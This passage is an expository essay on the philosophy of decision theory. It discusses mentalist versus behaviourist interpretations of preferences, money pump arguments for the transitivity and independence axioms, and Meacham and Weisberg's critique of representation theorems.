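Thoma replies that such an explanation involves a simple desire for coffee. The preferences in decision theory concern far more specific outcomes, since the description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the person. One outcome might be drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't late, with enough left for her flatmate. If preferences are mental states, she must have an attitude to each of these outcomes, which is hard to believe of someone who reaches for the coffee pot half asleep.

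Thoma thinks decision theory can still help to explain choices, but only indirectly. Suppose a woman who lives with a flatmate drinks coffee when the pot is full and tea when only one cup of coffee is left. We can infer that she cares about her flatmate, and this simpler attitude explains what she does. We can infer this from the pattern of her choices alone, without supposing that she has a complete mental ranking of breakfasts.

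Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists don't see electrons directly but infer their existence from the trails they leave in a cloud chamber. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Even if choices were an economist's only evidence, her theory could still be about beliefs and desires. They also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices, since scientists in other fields have often learned to observe what earlier generations could only guess at.

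Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer on one point, that economists shouldn't explain behaviour by brain processes. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, and think that beliefs and desires can explain a choice without any account of the neurons involved. A mentalist may therefore have as little interest in brain scans as Gul and Pesendorfer do.

Thoma's behaviourism is also milder than theirs. She accepts that economists must describe a person's options to match the person's beliefs about them. Otherwise, a man who puts salt in his tea because he thinks it is sugar would count as preferring salty tea. An economist who follows Thoma therefore still needs to know something about what people believe.

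The choice between the two interpretations changes what an expected-utility model claims, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust the model's predictions. If a utility function only summarizes a woman's past choices, the summary can be right even if she chooses differently tomorrow. If it describes a lasting desire, we have some reason to expect similar choices in new circumstances, but we need evidence that she has the desire. An economist who makes no claims about her motives avoids being wrong about them, but gives up the best reason to expect the pattern to continue.

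Hodgson's criticism about altruism also depends on how utility is interpreted. He argues that altruism can leave the altruist worse off overall, even after counting the warm glow of having helped, whereas a utility maximizer never voluntarily reduces her own utility. If utility is a feeling of satisfaction, a woman who gives away £50 and feels worse for it is a counterexample to utility maximization. If utility only summarizes choices, giving away the money had the higher utility because she chose it, and the model cannot represent her sacrifice.

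Okasha favours the mentalistic interpretation for description but, understandably, wants the behaviouristic one for questions about how people *should* choose. If utilities measure how strongly a person wants things, we need a reason why she should rank gambles by the average strength of her desires and ignore how widely the outcomes vary, which Allais thought a reasonable person might consider. If utilities only represent her preferences, the averaging follows from the axioms, and the defender of expected utility has to show only that rational preferences satisfy them.

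### A three-step trade

The usual way to show this is with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose a collector prefers painting B to painting C, A to B, and C to A, and would pay £10 to exchange any of them for the one she prefers. She owns C. A dealer makes her three offers:

1. She can have B for C and £10.
2. She can have A for B and £10.
3. She can have C for A and £10.

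She accepts each time and ends up with the painting she started with and £30 less. The dealer can then repeat the offers. Defenders of transitivity conclude that her preferences are irrational.

A collector whose preferences go round in a circle can still avoid being exploited by this dealer if she knows which trades are coming. If she held A at the third step, she would exchange it for C, so accepting A at the second step means ending up with C and £30 poorer. She would do better to make the first trade, refuse the second and keep B, which she prefers to C even at a cost of £10. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has designed a money pump with repeated offers that works even on some people who look ahead.

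Most of the evidence against expected utility concerns the independence axiom, and defending that axiom requires a different money pump. Someone who makes Allais's choices prefers A to B and D to C. C gives her an 11% chance of 100 million francs, and D gives her an 11% chance of playing a gamble, G, which will probably pay 500 million. Suppose she would choose 100 million for certain over G.

She starts with C and pays one franc to exchange it for D. If the 11% chance doesn't come up, she has lost a franc. If it does, she is about to play G, so she pays another franc to get 100 million instead. Either way, she would have been better off keeping C. If she prefers G to the 100 million, a similar pair of trades that starts from B and goes through A leaves her worse off than keeping B.

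She could avoid the loss by choosing D and resolving not to make the second exchange. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that such resolve can be rational. His opponents answer that when she refused the second exchange, she would be acting against the preference she had at that moment.

Few people ever meet a dealer like this. One reader of Sotala's post wondered why, if people don't have utility functions, forum members hadn't got rich by offering them Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them. He suggested that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. A person can therefore violate the axioms all her life without losing much money. Even if money pumps show that the axioms are good rules, they give us little reason to expect people to follow them.

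### What counts as a loss

In *Against utility functions* (2014), Yuan proposed that people on LessWrong should stop talking about utility functions when they discuss human ethics. Yuan was most worried about people who think they know their own utility function and say or do bizarre things because of it. In the discussion, Yuan added that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has hidden assumptions that people constantly violate, such as the assumption that an agent makes a single plan for all time. Another participant answered that a plan covering every contingency is mathematically equivalent to deciding as one goes along. Yuan replied that people don't come close to making such a plan.

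A commenter in the same thread objected that Dutch book arguments assume a person is trying to keep as much as possible of some resource, usually money. This is true of a bookmaker, who should make sure that nobody can exploit his odds. But most people have no single thing that they value above everything else, so we need some other way to decide when a change of mind is a mistake.

The participants considered a robot car that wants fuel when its tank is empty and none when it is full, which is consistent. A man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and to be single whenever he is in a relationship is harder to judge. One participant thought him inconsistent, because he wouldn't look back happily on his choices and might well take a pill to stop himself switching. Another pointed out that the pill would leave him either single for ever or unable to leave his current partner, and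 that he might reasonably refuse it. The first suggested talking to him, since he will probably describe the alternation without embarrassment if he enjoys it and may become defensive if he doesn't.

The objection doesn't make it rational for the collector to pay £30 to get her own painting back if she would rather have the painting and the £30. Someone who keeps giving up any resource, not just money, to exchange an apple for an orange and back again, without eating either, also seems inconsistent unless he is doing it for fun. To rule that out, we have to know what he gets from the trades. So using a money pump to show that a particular person is irrational requires some knowledge of that person's motives.

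### From rational preferences to real people

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that even if money pumps show that rational preferences obey the axioms, it doesn't follow that a rational person must maximize expected utility. A representation theorem shows only that we can represent her as doing so, and such a representation can be false, as it would be if we represented a cash machine as a human bank teller.

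They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he keeps protecting her. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

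Another of their characters, Jones, has a glass of good whisky. Given what he believes and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences obey the axioms, because a puritan who maximizes expected utility could have the same ones. If the axioms were all that rationality required, nobody could criticize Jones for wasting the whisky.

We could criticize him only by assuming that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are always the person's actual degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption fails both as a claim about psychology and as a definition. Nobody has evidence for the psychological claim, since real people violate the axioms and psychologists have never studied anyone who doesn't. If the assumption is a definition, telling people to maximize expected utility is empty advice, as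 it is whenever utilities merely represent preferences.

A weaker claim is that people should act *as if* they were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the premise that their preferences should obey the axioms. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a justification, but the theorem is still useful for calculation. An economist who has measured a few of a person's utilities can work out which of two complicated insurance policies the person should prefer, which would be much harder to do directly from the axioms.

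The economist still can't predict from any of this which policy she will actually buy. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but won't do so to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. The saving is $10 in both cases, and a shopper may agree that she ought to treat them alike but still make the trip only for the groceries. We could assign extra utility to bargains on food, but Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility includes every bias and habit, it no longer represents what people want. A psychologist might suspect that she compares the saving with the price, which makes it 20% for the groceries and less than half a percent for the computer. If so, we should expect her to drive across town to save $10 on a $60 kettle too.
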